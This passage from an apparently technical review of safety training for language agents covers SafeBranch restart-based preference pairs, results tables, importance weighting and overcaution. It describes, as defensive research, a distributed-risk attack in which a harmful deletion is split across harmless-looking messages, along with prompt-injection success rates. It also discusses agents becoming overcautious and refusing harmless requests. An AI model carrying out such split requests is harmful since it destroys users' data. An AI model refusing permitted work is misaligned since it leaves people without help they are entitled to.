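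The training code then deleted the advice, leaving one unsafe and one safe action after exactly the same history. When Lee and colleagues kept the advice in the training prompts, the trained agent completed 13.8% of test tasks safely, compared with 28.1% when the advice was deleted, because it had no advice to rely on at test time.

The 853 detected violations yielded 753 pairs. Merging duplicates left 743, a judge model accepted 675 of those, and the researchers kept 633 after reading them. They trained on only the 475 pairs that came from training tasks. Restarts produced about five times as many usable pairs as searching ordinary episodes for the same amount of time.

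Although the episodes were short, in 390 of the 743 candidate pairs (52%), seeing why the action was unsafe required information from an earlier step. The agent's second choice avoided the hazard in 255 of those 390 cases (65%).

Training began with brief imitation of the safe actions, then used DPO on the pairs. The table compares this with imitation alone and with DPO on whole episodes. Figures are percentages of tasks. The last two columns use altered versions of the benchmark's tasks, with an extra object in the scene or an unfamiliar target object.

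| Training | Completed, 32 test tasks | Completed safely, 32 test tasks | Completed safely, extra object | Completed safely, new target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Imitation of safe actions | 59.4 | 21.9 | 34.7 | 43.4 |
| DPO on whole episodes | 65.6 | 0.0 | 11.8 | 7.5 |
| SafeBranch | 59.4 | 28.1 | 35.5 | 46.9 |

Pairs of whole episodes had little effect, even when Lee and colleagues used only pairs in which both episodes completed the task. This fits the idea that two episodes differ in too many ways for a small dataset to show which difference mattered.

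The contrast between safe and unsafe actions seems to have added much less than the safe actions themselves. SafeBranch safely completed nine of the 32 test tasks, compared with seven for imitation alone. Lee and colleagues trained each method once and chose the best checkpoint using the same tasks, so a two-task gap is weak evidence of a real difference. On the altered tasks, the gaps were 0.8 and 3.5 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from restarting to find a safe action in the right situation.

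Hazards left at the end of the task remained the main kind of violation, occurring in nine of the ten test tasks that the trained agent completed unsafely. A GPT-4o critic that checked every step at run time did better than the trained agent, with 40.6% of tasks completed safely, but it required an extra model call per step.

The untrained agent in SafeBranch completed almost no tasks safely, so there were plenty of episodes to restart from. SafeBranch therefore does not show that restarts work when violations are rare. If violations occurred once in 1,000 episodes, finding 853 of them would take about 853,000 episodes, unless the developer searched for them or built them into the episodes.

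### Training on the last turn of a distributed risk

Developers can sample some late hazards without a restart by writing the history that leads up to them. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, trained agents to resist requests that split one harmful task over several messages, each of which looks harmless on its own. In one example, the user asks for a function that returns a delete command, then for another that returns the root directory, and finally asks the agent to combine and run them.

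Dai and colleagues recorded such conversations up to the last user message, just before the agent acts, and dropped those in which the harm had already happened. To get a safe action to train on, they gave the same model the whole task in one plain message, where the danger is obvious, and kept the responses that ended the task safely. They then added a component that reads the full history and steers the base model, and trained only this component to produce the safe action at the end of the long conversation. Because this training is supervised, it doesn't depend on the agent sampling both safe and unsafe actions.

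The method, ReDiR, used only 55 tasks for this training, all involving files. On the full benchmark of 365 tasks, which includes those 55, it cut successful attacks against Qwen3.5-9B from 62.2% to 5.5%. Attacks succeeded less than 7% of the time in eight kinds of tool environment that the training did not include. The effect on prompt injection was smaller, with the attack success rate on AgentDojo falling from 20.7% to 13.1%.

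This is good evidence that agents can learn to use information from much earlier in an episode when training places them at the decisive step. However, the right response in these attacks is always to stop, whereas the agent in the running example should leave the backups alone and finish the repair. SafeBranch's pairs teach this kind of response, because the judge model accepted a replacement action only if it advanced the task.

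### Correcting for the oversampling

All of these remedies make hazards more common in training than in use. Research on robots and self-driving cars dealt with this earlier. Prioritised replay, a method from 2016, reuses some stored experiences more often than others, but it cannot supply a violation that the agent never committed. Later work changed which situations enter the data. NADE, a 2021 method, oversamples dangerous traffic situations to estimate how often a self-driving car will crash. A paper by He and colleagues builds on a driving method that concentrates training on near misses and avoidable crashes.

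The standard correction is importance weighting. Let $P(s)$ be how often situation $s$ occurs in use, and $q(s)$ how often it occurs in training. Each episode gets the weight

$$w(s) = \frac{P(s)}{q(s)}$$

and for any quantity $f$, the weighted average in training then equals the ordinary average in use:

$$\sum_s q(s)\, w(s)\, f(s) = \sum_s P(s)\, f(s)$$

This requires $q(s)$ to be above zero wherever $P(s)$ is. If 1% of episodes lead to a hazardous situation during deployment but 50% do during training, hazardous episodes get a weight of 0.02 and ordinary ones get 1.98.

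At first sight, this undoes the oversampling. The hazardous episodes have the same total influence as before, but 50 times as many of them contribute to it, so the estimate is less noisy. With $g(s)$ as the gradient from situation $s$, and $\mathbb{E}_P$ as the average over situations in use, the variance of the weighted gradient from one episode is

$$\sum_s \frac{P(s)^2\, \|g(s)\|^2}{q(s)} - \left\| \mathbb{E}_P[g(s)] \right\|^2$$

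In the example, the part of the sum from hazardous episodes falls by a factor of 50, while the part from ordinary episodes roughly doubles. The variance is lowest when $q(s)$ is proportional to $P(s)\,\|g(s)\|$. If hazardous episodes have gradients ten times as large as ordinary ones, they should make up about 9% of the training data. They should make up half only if their gradients are 99 times as large.

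An episode's weight is the product of the ratios at each step, so it can become very small or very large when a developer alters the odds at many steps. A ratio of 0.9 at each of 60 steps gives a weight of about 0.002, and a ratio of 1.1 gives about 304. A few episodes then dominate the update. Changing only the starting situation, as a restart does, avoids this problem, though the developer still needs to estimate how often the agent gets into that situation in use.

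### Overcaution

Without the correction, the agent may become too careful. Suppose it can't tell from the context whether a directory holds backups or leftovers, and it earns 1 point for a correct deletion and loses 2 for a violation. If 1% of such deletions are violations in deployment, deleting earns 0.97 points on average there. If the extra sampling raises that share to half in training, deleting averages −0.5 points, and the agent learns to leave every such directory alone.

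If the agent can tell the two cases apart, the best behaviour is the same with or without oversampling, and the correction matters less. This is a reason to include harmless tasks that use the same tools in training. Some developers will want the extra caution, because losing a backup may do far more harm than leaving clutter. Adjusting the size of the penalty expresses that preference more clearly than relying on the sampling rate.

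There is some evidence of overcaution. After supervised training on generated episodes, the guard model of Zheng and colleagues was much less accurate on safe actions than on unsafe ones, although the data included safe uses of the same tools. They then gave more weight to whichever class the model got wrong more often. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this cut the accuracy gap from 13.0 to 8.0 points and raised the guarded agents' task performance by up to 6.7 points, but the rate of successful attacks rose by 0.3 points. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a version of Beacon without its measures for harmless requests refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 1.2% for the full method.

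Weighting the training examples can't make up for ordinary ones that the developer left out. He et al. tested this with a small classifier that had to learn one general rule and ten exceptions. One training set repeated a single exception but covered the ordinary cases broadly. The other covered all ten exceptions but repeated ordinary cases from a single region. Compared with the first set, the second raised accuracy on the nine exceptions that the first lacked from 45.4% to 77.2%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary cases from 92.4% to 70.8%.

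He and colleagues therefore kept their robots' original policy and trained a separate specialist policy on situations that a learned model predicted to be risky. In most of their experiments, that prediction also determined whether the original policy or the specialist acted. Failures fell by 59% to 67% on walking and object-handling tasks, and by 8% to 25% on benchmarks for robots that follow instructions. A language agent could use the same arrangement, but it would need a predictor that recognises the hazard before step 52.
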